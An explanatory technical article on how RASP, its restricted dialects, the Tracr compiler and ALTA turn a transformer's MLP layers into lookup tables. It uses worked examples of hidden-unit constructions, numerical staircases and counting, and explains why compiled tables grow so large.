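# How RASP, Tracr and Learned Transformer Programs Represent MLP Layers as Lookup Tables

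## MLP layers, RASP and the elementwise operation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a small programming language for describing what a transformer computes. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced it to give transformers an abstract model, as finite state machines had long done for recurrent networks, an older design. RASP has two kinds of instruction because a transformer has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately.

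Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) later built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained transformers, called Transformer Programs, that can be converted exactly into readable code. In both cases, an MLP layer can be a lookup table, which lists the output for every possible input. It is harder to tell whether such tables also describe the MLP layers of ordinary language models, which seem to hold many facts. The answer depends on what an MLP layer does and what RASP assumes about it.

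### What an MLP layer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The usual name for the vector is the residual stream, and Lindner and colleagues describe it as a type of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. In an attention layer, each of several attention heads scores pairs of positions and copies over a weighted average of what stands at the high-scoring ones. In an MLP layer nothing crosses from one position to another. The layer computes

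MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

where x is the vector of d numbers at one position, W₁ is a matrix with d rows and h columns, W₂ is a matrix with h rows and d columns, and σ is a nonlinear function. Tracr uses the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone.

The layer has h hidden units, each with one column of W₁ and one row of W₂. Each unit computes a weighted sum of x using its column, applies σ, and multiplies its row by the result. The layer then sums the outputs of all h units and adds the total to the residual stream. Suppose the vector at some position is (3, 1, 0), and a hidden unit has the column (1, −1, 0) and the row (0, 0, 1). The weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2, the ReLU leaves it at 2, and the unit outputs (0, 0, 2). Adding this to the residual stream gives (3, 1, 2). If the vector were (1, 3, 0), the weighted sum would be −2, the ReLU would change it to 0, and the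 unit would add nothing. This unit therefore adds to the third dimension the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, if it does.

An MLP layer applies the same two matrices at every position, so two positions that hold the same vector get the same output, whatever text surrounds them. Any information about the context that the layer uses has to reach the position beforehand through attention.

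### Categorical and numerical variables

A compiler has to represent a program's variables as vectors of numbers, and Tracr does this in two ways. A categorical variable has finitely many values, and each value gets its own dimension. The variable is encoded as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the dimension of its current value and 0 elsewhere. With the vocabulary {a, b, c}, for example, the token b becomes (0, 1, 0). A numerical variable takes up a single dimension, and the number in that dimension is its value.

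One-hot vectors make arbitrary functions easy to represent, but they use many dimensions. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row of the matrix, and the row for 3 can be unrelated to the row for 4. If 3 and 4 are instead sizes along the same dimension, an MLP layer can only treat them very differently by bending its output sharply between them, and every bend takes a hidden unit. However, a position in a text of 1,000 tokens fills 1,000 dimensions as a categorical variable and only one as a numerical variable.

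### The instructions of RASP

Everything in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input, or a grid that relates the positions of the input to each other. Two sequences come for free. On the string "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. (Strictly, `tokens` is a function that returns this sequence when given "hello"; Weiss and colleagues call such functions s-ops, and themselves advise thinking in terms of sequences.)

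An elementwise operation applies one function to the values at each position. `indices + 1` is an elementwise operation, and so is a comparison of two sequences position by position. To move information between positions a program uses the select-aggregate operation. `select` takes two sequences and a comparison and marks, for each position, which other positions satisfy the comparison. `aggregate` then averages the values of a further sequence over the marked positions. The following program, adapted from a function of Weiss and colleagues, computes what fraction of the letters so far are an "l":

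```
is_l  = 1 if tokens == "l" else 0
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_l)
```

On "hello" it gives:

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `is_l` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `frac` | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At the last position, `prevs` marks all five positions. Two of them hold an "l", so the fraction is 0.4. The first line of the program represents an MLP layer, and the other two represent an attention head.

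RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Translating a program into an architecture therefore mostly means ordering its operations. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head in some layer after its inputs are ready, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest layer where everything it depends on is available. The number of layers and heads a task needs can then be predicted from the program, but the number of hidden units cannot. Weiss and colleagues tested these predictions by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, including reversing a string, sorting it and checking brackets. On seven of the eight, the best of four training runs got above 99.5% accuracy.

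### The unrestricted function

In RASP, an elementwise operation may apply any function. Weiss and colleagues write that these operations "have overall not been restricted in any meaningful way", and they justify this with the universal approximation theorem of Hornik and others (1989). As they state it, an MLP with large enough input and hidden dimensions can approximate any Borel-measurable function arbitrarily closely. (Borel-measurable functions include practically every function anyone would write down.) A full compilation would have to find MLP weights for each elementwise operation, which they leave outside the scope of the work.

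The theorem guarantees that some MLP exists but does not specify how wide it must be, and RASP's accounting leaves width out. One of the paper's examples, `(tokens if (indices%2==0) else "-")`, turns "hello" into "h-l-o" and uses the remainder after division as an ordinary elementwise step. By the same rule, a program may test whether each index is prime, and this counts as one instruction, just as adding 1 does.

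Adding 1 to a numerical variable n takes far fewer hidden units than testing whether n is prime. One hidden unit is enough to write n + 1 into a fresh dimension. For the prime test, suppose the output must be above one half for primes and below it for other numbers. From 1 to 100, the correct answer changes 48 times. With a single number as input, a layer of h ReLU units computes a function made of at most h + 1 straight pieces, and each piece can cross one half only once. The layer therefore needs at least 47 hidden units. Since there are infinitely many primes, no fixed number of units is enough for all n. If n is given as a one-hot vector instead, the difference disappears, because both operations need a table with 100 rows, and neither table covers numbers above 100.

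An experiment by Weiss and colleagues suggests that trained transformers can do substantial computation in the elementwise step. Their program for sorting needs two layers, but training transformers with one layer fewer lowered average accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.0%. For reversing a string, removing a layer lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. Because the one-layer sorting models had fairly uniform attention patterns, Weiss and colleagues think the models had learned something like a bucket sort, in which attention counts how often each letter of the alphabet occurs and each position then works out locally which letter belongs there. If they are right, the elementwise step did a whole layer's worth of sorting, which was possible only because the alphabet was small and fixed.

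### How later dialects restrict the step

In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) say that three strong assumptions make RASP unsuitable for compiling into standard transformers. One is that RASP allows unrestricted elementwise functions, and the other two concern attention. Their dialect of RASP is one of several that restrict the elementwise step, for different purposes.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, restrict B-RASP to sequences of true/false values. A program starts with one sequence for each letter of the alphabet, true wherever that letter occurs. An elementwise operation can then define a new sequence whose value at position i is a Boolean combination (and, or, not) of earlier sequences at the same position. In their program for checking brackets nested at most two deep, attention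 operations fetch each bracket's neighbours, and an elementwise operation then marks a bracket as immediately matched if it is a left bracket followed by a right one, or a right bracket preceded by a left one.

B-RASP was designed to prove an exact theorem. Its programs recognise the same languages as transformers that have no position embeddings and in which every head attends to a single earlier or later position. These are the star-free languages, which can be built from single letters by union, concatenation and complement. The proof can turn such a transformer into a program because only finitely many different values ever occur inside it, however long the input, so a fixed number of bits can represent each one.

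The Boolean rule covers any function from one finite set to another, because every such function has a truth table and any truth table can be written as a Boolean combination. For example, seven true/false sequences can hold a number from 0 to 127, and testing whether that number is prime is a single B-RASP operation, though the programmer has to write out the formula. B-RASP cannot represent a number that grows with the length of the input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) still uses B-RASP with the same elementwise rule, and relies on that rule for a step in a proof about how computationally hard it is to analyse such transformers.

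In *Transformers as Transducers*, Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024) extend B-RASP in stages to study transformers that map strings to strings. Their version of B-RASP has letters as well as truth values. An elementwise expression can test whether two letters are equal and choose between letters with an if-else. They remark that one could add arbitrary operations on truth values or letters, which is unsurprising because both sets are finite. Their next dialect, B-RASP[pos], adds whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, where n is the length of the input. It allows addition, subtraction and comparison of these numbers, but not multiplication or division, and clips results outside the range to its ends. A third dialect, S-RASP, adds running totals over positions, which attention computes, and leaves the elementwise rules unchanged.

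B-RASP computes exactly the first-order rational string functions, such as moving the last letter of a string to the front. B-RASP[pos] can compute all the first-order regular functions, such as reversing every stretch of text between two markers. To do the reversal, the program adds the indices of the previous and next markers at each position, subtracts the position's own index, and copies the letter at the resulting index.

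In RASP, `indices%3` computes the remainder after division by 3 in one elementwise operation. The equivalent B-RASP[pos] program takes several lines and relies partly on attention. It triples each index, discards the results that clipping has made wrong, and then uses attention to search the string, from each position i, for a position j with 3j = i.

C-RASP, the dialect of Yang and Chiang, has truth values and counts. A count begins as the number of positions up to i at which some condition holds, and attention computes it. Elementwise operations may add and subtract counts, take the smaller or larger of two, choose between two depending on a truth value, and test whether one count is at most another. Truth values combine with "and" and "not". That is enough to check whether brackets balance. On the string "())(" the program runs as follows:

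| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| right brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| more right than left? | no | no | yes | no |
| violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no violations, and counts equal? | no | yes | no | no |

The program's answer at the last position is its verdict on the string. The two counts are equal there, but the program rejects the string because of the violation at the third position.

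Yang and Chiang chose these operations because they could prove that a standard transformer, with softmax attention and layer normalisation, computes them exactly for inputs of any length. One transformer block is enough for each addition, subtraction, comparison or Boolean operation. Attention produces averages, so the compiled transformer stores a count C at position i as C/(i + 1). Two counts at the same position can still be compared because both are divided by the same number.

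C-RASP cannot express the prime test. On a string consisting only of a's, each initial sequence is constant, so its count either stays at 0 or grows linearly with position. Sums, differences, minima and maxima of linear counts are also linear from some position on, and comparing two of them gives the same answer from some position on. Counting the results of these comparisons again gives counts that are eventually linear. Every truth value in the program therefore eventually settles, whereas the answer to a prime test would keep changing as the string grows. The same argument rules out testing whether the length is even.

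*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) calls RASP "too expressive", partly because it allows arbitrarily complex functions at each position, which a transformer could represent in theory but would struggle to learn from examples. It also objects that RASP programs may need different weights for each input length, mainly because of how they handle indices. The paper's dialect, RASP-L, limits all variables to 8-bit integers. It allows indices only to be compared by order or moved to the next or previous index, so a program cannot halve an index. Both rules restrict the values and leave the function applied to an ordinary token unrestricted. But a function of one 8-bit variable has only 256 possible inputs, so any such function is a table of 256 rows.

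Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. They conjecture that this tends to happen when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. A RASP program can easily solve parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, by counting the ones and taking the remainder after division by 2. RASP-L has no such program because the count can outgrow any fixed range, and the transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training. When they let the model write out its running state, which does have a short RASP-L program, most training runs reached perfect accuracy at length 50 once the training strings were longer than about 35. This fits the view that RASP misrepresents the difficulty of the elementwise step,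 but it does not isolate that step, because the model may already fail at summing over a long string, before it takes the remainder. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture only as a predictive tool and do not claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones.

### Why a finite table fixes the vocabulary and the length

Tracr keeps RASP's freedom in the choice of function but limits the inputs. Before producing any weights, the compiler works out which values each variable in the program could take. Lindner and colleagues point out that this set is always finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. For categorical inputs and outputs, the MLP layer can therefore be a lookup table, with weights for every possible value. For numerical ones, Tracr uses piecewise linear approximations.

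A token outside the vocabulary, or a position beyond the maximum length, has no dimension in the residual stream and no row in any table. Handling a longer input requires compiling the program again with a higher limit. A variable's number of possible values can also grow faster than the maximum length. In the "hello" program above, `frac` can take 5 values if inputs have at most 3 letters, 33 for at most 10 letters, and 3,045 for at most 100. A later instruction that treated `frac` as a categorical variable would need a table row for each value.

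A lookup table limits the length of the input when its variables take on new values as the text gets longer, as indices, counts and fractions do. B-RASP's truth tables are also finite, but they work on inputs of any length because a true/false variable always has two values. D-RASP, a dialect that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) designed in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* for reading programs out of trained models, has an index variable, and it too fixes a finite alphabet and a maximum length at the outset. C-RASP can do without a maximum length because it compares two counts using a rule that works for numbers of any size, rather than a list of cases.

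## How Tracr turns an elementwise operation into MLP weights

Tracr compiles a RASP program in six steps. It turns the program into a graph with one node per operation, works out which values each node can output, and translates each node separately into an MLP block or an attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues write in the code's documentation that the compiler computes the weights directly, with "no gradient descent required".

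Weiss and colleagues had left open how to find MLP weights for an arbitrary function. Tracr solves this problem in the second and third steps by reducing the function to a finite list of cases and then building a block of hidden units that reproduces the list.

### From a function to a list of cases

The function in an elementwise operation is ordinary Python code. Tracr runs it on every value the input can take and never analyses the code itself. For `tokens`, those values are the vocabulary, and for `indices` they are the whole numbers from 0 to one less than the maximum length. If the vocabulary is {0, 1, 2}, the possible values of `tokens + 1` are 1, 2 and 3. When a function has two inputs, Tracr runs it on every pair of input values. If a value causes an arithmetic error, as 0 does in 1/x, Tracr logs a warning and leaves that case out.

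Running through all pairs of input values can produce outputs that never occur. With the vocabulary {0, 1}, both `tokens` and `1 - tokens` can be 0 or 1, so Tracr lists 0, 1 and 2 as possible values of their sum, although the sum is always 1. Lindner and colleagues accept this because the list only needs to include every value the variable takes, and extra values only add some unused dimensions and table rows.

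Tracr also needs an encoding for each variable. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical, and the choice mostly depends on how the program uses the variable next. `select` can only compare categorical variables. A variable that `aggregate` averages over several positions has to be numerical, because averaging the one-hot vectors for 2 and 4 does not give the one-hot vector for 3. When a program needs the same quantity in both forms, the programmer has to insert an elementwise operation that converts one into the other. In RASP this operation returns its input unchanged, but in the compiled transformer it takes up hidden units like any other function.

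Before building the blocks, Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations. If a program triples the index and then takes the remainder after division by 5, the compiled model contains one table that maps the index directly to the remainder. This saves a layer and the dimensions that the tripled index would have needed. It also leaves no trace of the tripling in the weights, so another program that computes the same remainders differently could compile to exactly the same weights.

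The number of inputs and the encodings then determine which block Tracr builds. Lindner and colleagues call an operation with one input a Map and one with two inputs a SequenceMap.

| Input | Output | Block |
|---|---|---|
| one categorical | categorical | table with one hidden unit per possible output |
| one categorical | numerical | table with a single hidden unit |
| one numerical | categorical or numerical | buckets around the known input values |
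| two categorical | categorical | table with one hidden unit per pair of inputs |
| two numerical | numerical | weighted sum of the inputs |

Tracr has no block for other functions of two numerical variables. To multiply two numbers, for example, a program has to represent both as categorical variables and look up the product.

### One categorical input

Suppose a program computes `indices % 2` and the maximum length is 4. The index takes up four dimensions and the remainder two. Tracr gives the block one hidden unit for each possible output, and puts the whole table into the first matrix, W₁:

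| | unit for 0 | unit for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| index 0 | 1 | 0 |
| index 1 | 0 | 1 |
| index 2 | 1 | 0 |
| index 3 | 0 | 1 |

At index 3 the input is the one-hot vector (0, 0, 0, 1), which picks out the bottom row, (0, 1). The ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged. W₂ has a 1 for each unit and copies the result into the two dimensions for the remainder.

The ReLU has no effect here because every weighted sum is either 0 or 1, so the block is a linear map. The same holds for any function of a single categorical variable, whether it is the prime test or `indices + 1`. Such a function doesn't need an MLP layer, because whatever reads the variable next begins by multiplying it by a matrix, and a compiler could multiply the table into that matrix in advance. Tracr still builds an MLP block for it, as it does for every elementwise operation.

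If the output is numerical, the block has only one hidden unit. Its column in W₁ lists the output for each input value, and W₂ passes the result on with a weight of 1. Because the ReLU comes after W₁, a negative output would become 0 as the compiler is written. A categorical output of −1 is unaffected, because −1 is only the label of a dimension, and the number stored in that dimension is 1.

### A table with 3 by 4 inputs

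With two inputs, the ReLU becomes necessary. Take a variable x with the values 0, 1 and 2, a variable y with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the function `(x * y) % 5`. It has five possible outputs:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A linear map on the one-hot vectors for x and y can only add a contribution from x to a contribution from y, so it cannot compute the output dimension for the answer 1. That dimension should be 1 for the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 3), and 0 for (1, 3) and (2, 1). The outputs for the first two pairs should therefore sum to 2, and the outputs for the other two should sum to 0. But under a linear map the two sums are equal, because each adds the same four contributions, from x = 1, x = 2, y = 1 and y = 3.

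Tracr's solution is to detect each pair separately. The block has 3 × 4 = 12 hidden units, and the unit for the pair (i, j) computes

ReLU(xᵢ + yⱼ − 1)

where xᵢ is the dimension that holds a 1 when x = i, and yⱼ is the corresponding dimension for y. The −1 is the unit's threshold. Tracr's MLP layers have no separate constant terms, so the residual stream contains an extra dimension called `one`, which always holds a 1, and every unit reads it with a weight of −1.

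If both inputs match, the unit computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one matches, it gets 0, and if neither does, it gets −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. For x = 2 and y = 3, the 12 units behave as follows:

| Unit for | Weighted sum | After the ReLU | Answer it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
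| (1, 2) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last unit is active. Its row in W₂ has a single 1, in the output dimension for the answer 1, so the block writes the one-hot vector for 1 into the residual stream. This is correct, since 2 × 3 = 6 leaves a remainder of 1.

The block reads eight dimensions: three for x, four for y, and `one`. W₁ therefore has 8 × 12 = 96 weights, of which 36 are nonzero, three for each unit. W₂ has 12 × 5 = 60 weights, of which 12 are nonzero. In total, 48 of the 156 weights are nonzero, and each is 1 or −1. In the assembled model, the matrices also have rows and columns for the other variables in the residual stream, and the entries there are all zero for this block.

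Only W₂ depends on the function. W₁ only identifies the pair, so it would be the same for addition, a comparison or a random assignment of answers. Any function of x and y with five possible outputs therefore needs 12 hidden units and 48 nonzero weights, even if the function has regularities. The number of hidden units is the product of the number of values each input can take, so it grows quickly.

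Any threshold of at least 1 but less than 2 would single out the matching pair. Tracr uses 1, which conveniently makes the active unit output exactly 1. But this leaves no margin, because when a unit has one matching input, the ReLU's input is exactly 0, and any small increase would produce a nonzero output. The table therefore relies on its inputs being exact one-hot vectors.

This can fail if attention delivers a mixture of values. Suppose x reaches the position through a head that attends equally to two positions, one with x = 1 and one with x = 2. The residual stream then holds 0.5 in both dimensions. If y = 3, the units for (1, 3) and (2, 3) both output 0.5, and the block writes half of the answer 3 and half of the answer 1. If y is also an even mixture of two values, every sum is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the block writes nothing. Lindner and colleagues therefore allow a head to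 move categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. Tracr cannot check this condition at compile time, so a program that violates it compiles without an error and gives wrong answers.

### Three or more inputs

Tracr has no block for functions of three inputs, so Lindner and colleagues nest two SequenceMaps. The first combines two of the inputs into a new categorical variable, and the second combines that variable with the third input. In general, the intermediate variable has to record both input values. If the inputs have 3, 4 and 2 values, the first block has 3 × 4 = 12 hidden units and writes a variable with 12 values, and the second has 12 × 2 = 24 hidden units.

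The intermediate variable can often have fewer values than there are pairs, because the function does not depend on every detail of the pair. For example, the majority of three bits a, b and c depends only on c and on how many of a and b are 1. The first block can therefore output the sum a + b, which has three possible values, and the second block then needs 3 × 2 = 6 units. It would need 8 if the intermediate variable had a separate value for each of the four possible pairs. Tracr only runs the functions it receives, so the programmer has to write this reduction into the program.

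Nesting also adds depth, because the second block takes the first block's output as input and so must go in a later MLP layer. A single layer could handle three inputs directly, with units of the form ReLU(xᵢ + yⱼ + zₖ − 2), each active only when all three inputs match. For inputs with 3, 4 and 2 values, this would take the same 24 units as the second block above and make the first block and the intermediate variable unnecessary.

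Pair variables are also useful for attention. In Tracr, `select` compares one variable at each position with one variable at the others. If a head should attend only where two conditions hold at once, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the programmer first use an elementwise operation to combine the variables into pairs and then compare the pairs.

### Numerical inputs

A numerical variable has only one dimension, so the MLP block cannot give each value its own row. In Lindner and colleagues' design, the first matrix sorts the input into buckets, one around each known input value, and the second assigns an output to each bucket.

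Two ReLU units are enough to tell on which side of a boundary t the input x lies:

step(x) = ReLU(L(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(L(x − t))

where L is a large number. If x is above t, the two terms differ by exactly 1. If x is below t − 1/L, both are 0. In between, the difference climbs from 0 to 1 along a ramp of width 1/L. A sum of such steps gives a staircase, and W₂ determines how far the output jumps at each boundary.

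Take the function x² with the known inputs −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and put the boundaries halfway between neighbouring inputs. The output starts at 4, the square of −2, and changes as x passes each boundary:

| Boundary | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Output after the jump | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The input x = 2 is above the first four boundaries, so the output is 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 4. The construction uses ten hidden units for the five boundaries and one for the starting value.

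The output is exact at the six known inputs, but an input of 2.3 would also give 4 instead of 5.29. The block is a lookup table whose keys are sizes along one dimension, so it does not compute squares in general. Tracr builds a staircase even for `n + 1`, which a single hidden unit could compute, because it has only a list of inputs and outputs.

The weighted sum of two numerical variables is the only arithmetic in Tracr that does not go through a table, and the programmer has to use a special operation for it. The sum s = ax + by can be negative, but ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) equals s for either sign, so two hidden units can compute it without a list of values.

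A Tracr setting, 100 by default, controls how steep the steps are. Larger values make the approximation more accurate but also make the weights larger, and very large weights cause numerical errors.

### `is_x` in a compiled program

Lindner and colleagues' main example is the program `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It works like the earlier "hello" program, but with "x" in place of "l". The elementwise operation `is_x` tests whether each token is "x".

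The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the one-hot vectors for the token and its position, the constant `one`, and a marker for a special token that Tracr requires at the start of every sequence. The other two hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

`is_x` has a categorical input and a numerical output, so its block is a table with one hidden unit. The unit reads the dimension for the token "x" with a weight of 1 and the dimensions for all other tokens with a weight of 0. It writes its result into the dimension for `is_x`. On the string "xacx", the two variables come out as follows:

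| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attention head that follows averages `is_x` over all positions so far, so `is_x` has to be numerical. The program needs one MLP layer followed by one attention layer. Tracr's architecture alternates the two kinds of layer, starting with attention, so the compiled model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. The active MLP layer only copies the number in one dimension into another. In this model, the attention head could have read the dimension for the token "x" directly.

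Tracr's list of possible values for `frac_prevs` is incomplete. For an average of zeros and ones, the published compiler lists only 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to one over the maximum length. It leaves out 2/3, which occurs whenever two of the first three tokens are "x", so the list is not the superset of actual values that Lindner and colleagues describe.

This does no harm in `frac_prevs`, because the average is the final output and no table takes it as input. But suppose the program then tested whether the fraction is above 0.6, with a maximum length of 3. The known inputs would be 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. With boundaries halfway between them, 2/3 would fall into the bucket for 1/2, and the test would wrongly return false.

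### Counting with `selector_width`

RASP's `selector_width` instruction counts how many positions a `select` has marked. Tracr's sorting program uses it to place each token, since the number of smaller tokens gives the token's position in the sorted sequence. Attention cannot count directly because it computes averages. Weiss and colleagues had built the instruction out of other RASP operations, but Lindner and colleagues found that compiling it straight into one attention head and one MLP layer was more efficient.

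The attention head attends to the marked positions and also, in every case, to the special token at the start. It averages a variable that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. If w positions are marked, the average is

x = 1/(1 + w)

and the MLP layer has to recover the count as w = 1/x − 1. In "hello", two positions hold an "l". A head that looks for them averages over three positions, including the start token, and gets 1/3. The MLP layer should then output 3 − 1 = 2.

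Written in RASP, `1/x - 1` is a short piece of arithmetic. In the compiled transformer it is a list of cases like any other numerical function. The count can be any whole number from 0 to the maximum length n, so Tracr knows in advance which n + 1 averages can occur. For n = 5 they are:

| Average x | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count w | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

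The first matrix determines which bucket x falls into, and the second writes that bucket's count. Tracr rounds each count to a whole number when it builds the table, because floating-point division can be slightly off and the result has to match one of the listed counts. The output can be numerical or categorical. Sorting needs the categorical form because the next attention head compares the count with the indices, so a single MLP layer both inverts the fraction and encodes the resulting count as a one-hot vector.

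The attention head also writes an average at the start token, and the table adds a count there, but the rest of the model is built for that position to hold only its own marker. One extra hidden unit in the MLP layer, active only at the start token, subtracts both the average and the count.

The approximation becomes harder as the maximum length grows. The two smallest averages, 1/n and 1/(n + 1), differ by 1/(n(n + 1)). For n = 5 the difference is about 0.033, which leaves room for the 0.01-wide ramp in the construction above with L = 100. For n = 100 the difference is about 0.0001, so neighbouring ramps overlap and the table blurs large counts together unless the steps are much steeper. Counting over longer inputs therefore requires larger weights as well as more rows, and the weights must grow roughly with the square of the maximum length.

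## Why compiled tables are so large and how they can be shrunk

Tracr's table for `(x * y) % 5` has 12 hidden units because x has three possible values and y has four. If a function has n inputs with K values each, there are Kⁿ combinations, and a lookup table has a row for every one of them. Because Tracr has to nest two-input tables when there are more than two inputs, it needs slightly more hidden units than that, as well as dimensions for the intermediate variables. If each input has ten values and the intermediate variables record every combination so far, the sizes are:

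| Number of inputs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the full table | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Hidden units in Tracr's chain | 100 | 1,100 | 11,100 | 111,100 |
| Dimensions for intermediate variables | 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 11,100 |

The pair variables that let an attention head test two conditions at once grow in the same way. Two variables with 100 values each become one variable with 10,000 dimensions, and computing it takes 10,000 hidden units. The compiler could combine variables like this automatically, but Lindner and colleagues left that feature out, partly because the combination is so inefficient.

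The Kⁿ growth comes from the lookup table itself, because any compiler that lists every case must list Kⁿ of them. The rest of the waste in a compiled model comes from how Tracr finds the cases and fits the tables into a transformer.

### Waste that comes from the compiler

Tracr lists the possible values of each variable without accounting for how variables depend on each other, so unused rows can make up most of a table. If a program applies a function to a = `indices % 10` and b = `indices % 5`, Tracr builds 50 hidden units, one for each pair of values. But a determines b (if a is 7, b must be 2), so only ten pairs can occur, and the other 40 units are never active. A compiler could avoid this by tracking which values occur together, but in general, finding the exact set may require running the program on every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.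 Lindner and colleagues use simple heuristics instead.

Tracr also gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream in every layer, even if only one layer reads it. If a program computes ten categorical variables in turn, each from the one before and each with 100 possible values, Tracr gives them 1,000 dimensions, although 200 would be enough at any moment, 100 for the variable that a layer reads and 100 for the one it writes. The extra dimensions make every MLP layer larger, because each hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight per dimension. To reuse dimensions, the model would have to erase old values, which a layer can do only by adding their negatives.

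Nearly all of the weights in a compiled table are zero. A hidden unit in a two-input table has four nonzero weights, however large the model. If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, the unit has 2,000 weights, so 99.8% of them are zero. These zeros take up space only because a standard transformer stores its matrices in full. A list of the nonzero weights would be 500 times shorter, before counting the space needed to record their positions.

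Some layers do nothing, because the architecture has to alternate attention and MLP layers. `frac_prevs` has two idle layers, and `sort_unique`, the compiled program for sorting without duplicates, has one among its four. Tracr also assigns operations to layers by a heuristic that sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a constraint solver could assign operations more efficiently and that compression could deal with the reserved dimensions, but neither would remove rows from the lookup tables.

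### Transition rules in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of table rows. ALTA is a programming language with its own compiler, inspired by RASP and Tracr. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads, and a function for the MLP layer. The compiled transformer uses the same attention and MLP weights in every layer, so running more layers works like running more iterations of a loop.

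ALTA represents the MLP function as a set of transition rules, which are if-then statements that each set one variable when certain variables have specified values. At most one rule may apply to a variable at a time, and if none applies, the variable keeps its value.

One of Shaw and colleagues' examples is a program for parity that works from left to right, one position per layer. Each position has a variable `parity`, which starts as the bit itself, and a variable `done`, which starts as 1 only at the first position. Attention copies the left neighbour's values into `parity_left` and `done_left`. Once the left neighbour is done, the position updates its own parity and marks itself as done. This takes seven rules:

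| Rule | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | done = 0, done_left = 1, parity_left = 1, parity = 0 | parity becomes 1 |
| 2 | done = 0, done_left = 1, parity_left = 1, parity = 1 | parity becomes 0 |
| 3 | done = 0, done_left = 1 | done becomes 1 |
| 4 | parity_left = 0 | clear parity_left |
| 5 | parity_left = 1 | clear parity_left |
| 6 | done_left = 0 | clear done_left |
| 7 | done_left = 1 | clear done_left |

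The compiler turns each rule into one hidden unit. The unit has a weight of 1 on the dimension for each value in its conditions and a bias of 1 − N, where N is the number of conditions. The total is 1 if all conditions hold and at most 0 otherwise. ALTA then applies a ReLU clipped at 1. To change a variable, the unit writes −1 into the dimension for the old value and +1 into the dimension for the new one.

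Suppose that `parity`, `parity_left` and `done_left` are 1 and `done` is 0 at some position. All four conditions of rule 2 hold, so its unit computes 4 − 3 = 1. Rule 1 fails on its last condition, so its unit computes 3 − 3 = 0. Rules 3, 5 and 7 also apply. The four active units change `parity` to 0 and `done` to 1, and empty the two variables that hold the neighbour's values.

A Tracr unit for the pair (i, j) is the special case of a rule with two conditions and the constant −1. Tracr's table has a rule for every combination of input values, and each rule has a condition on every input, whereas a rule in ALTA can leave inputs out. With five inputs of ten values each, a rule with conditions on only two of them replaces 1,000 rows, because the other three can take 10 × 10 × 10 combinations of values.

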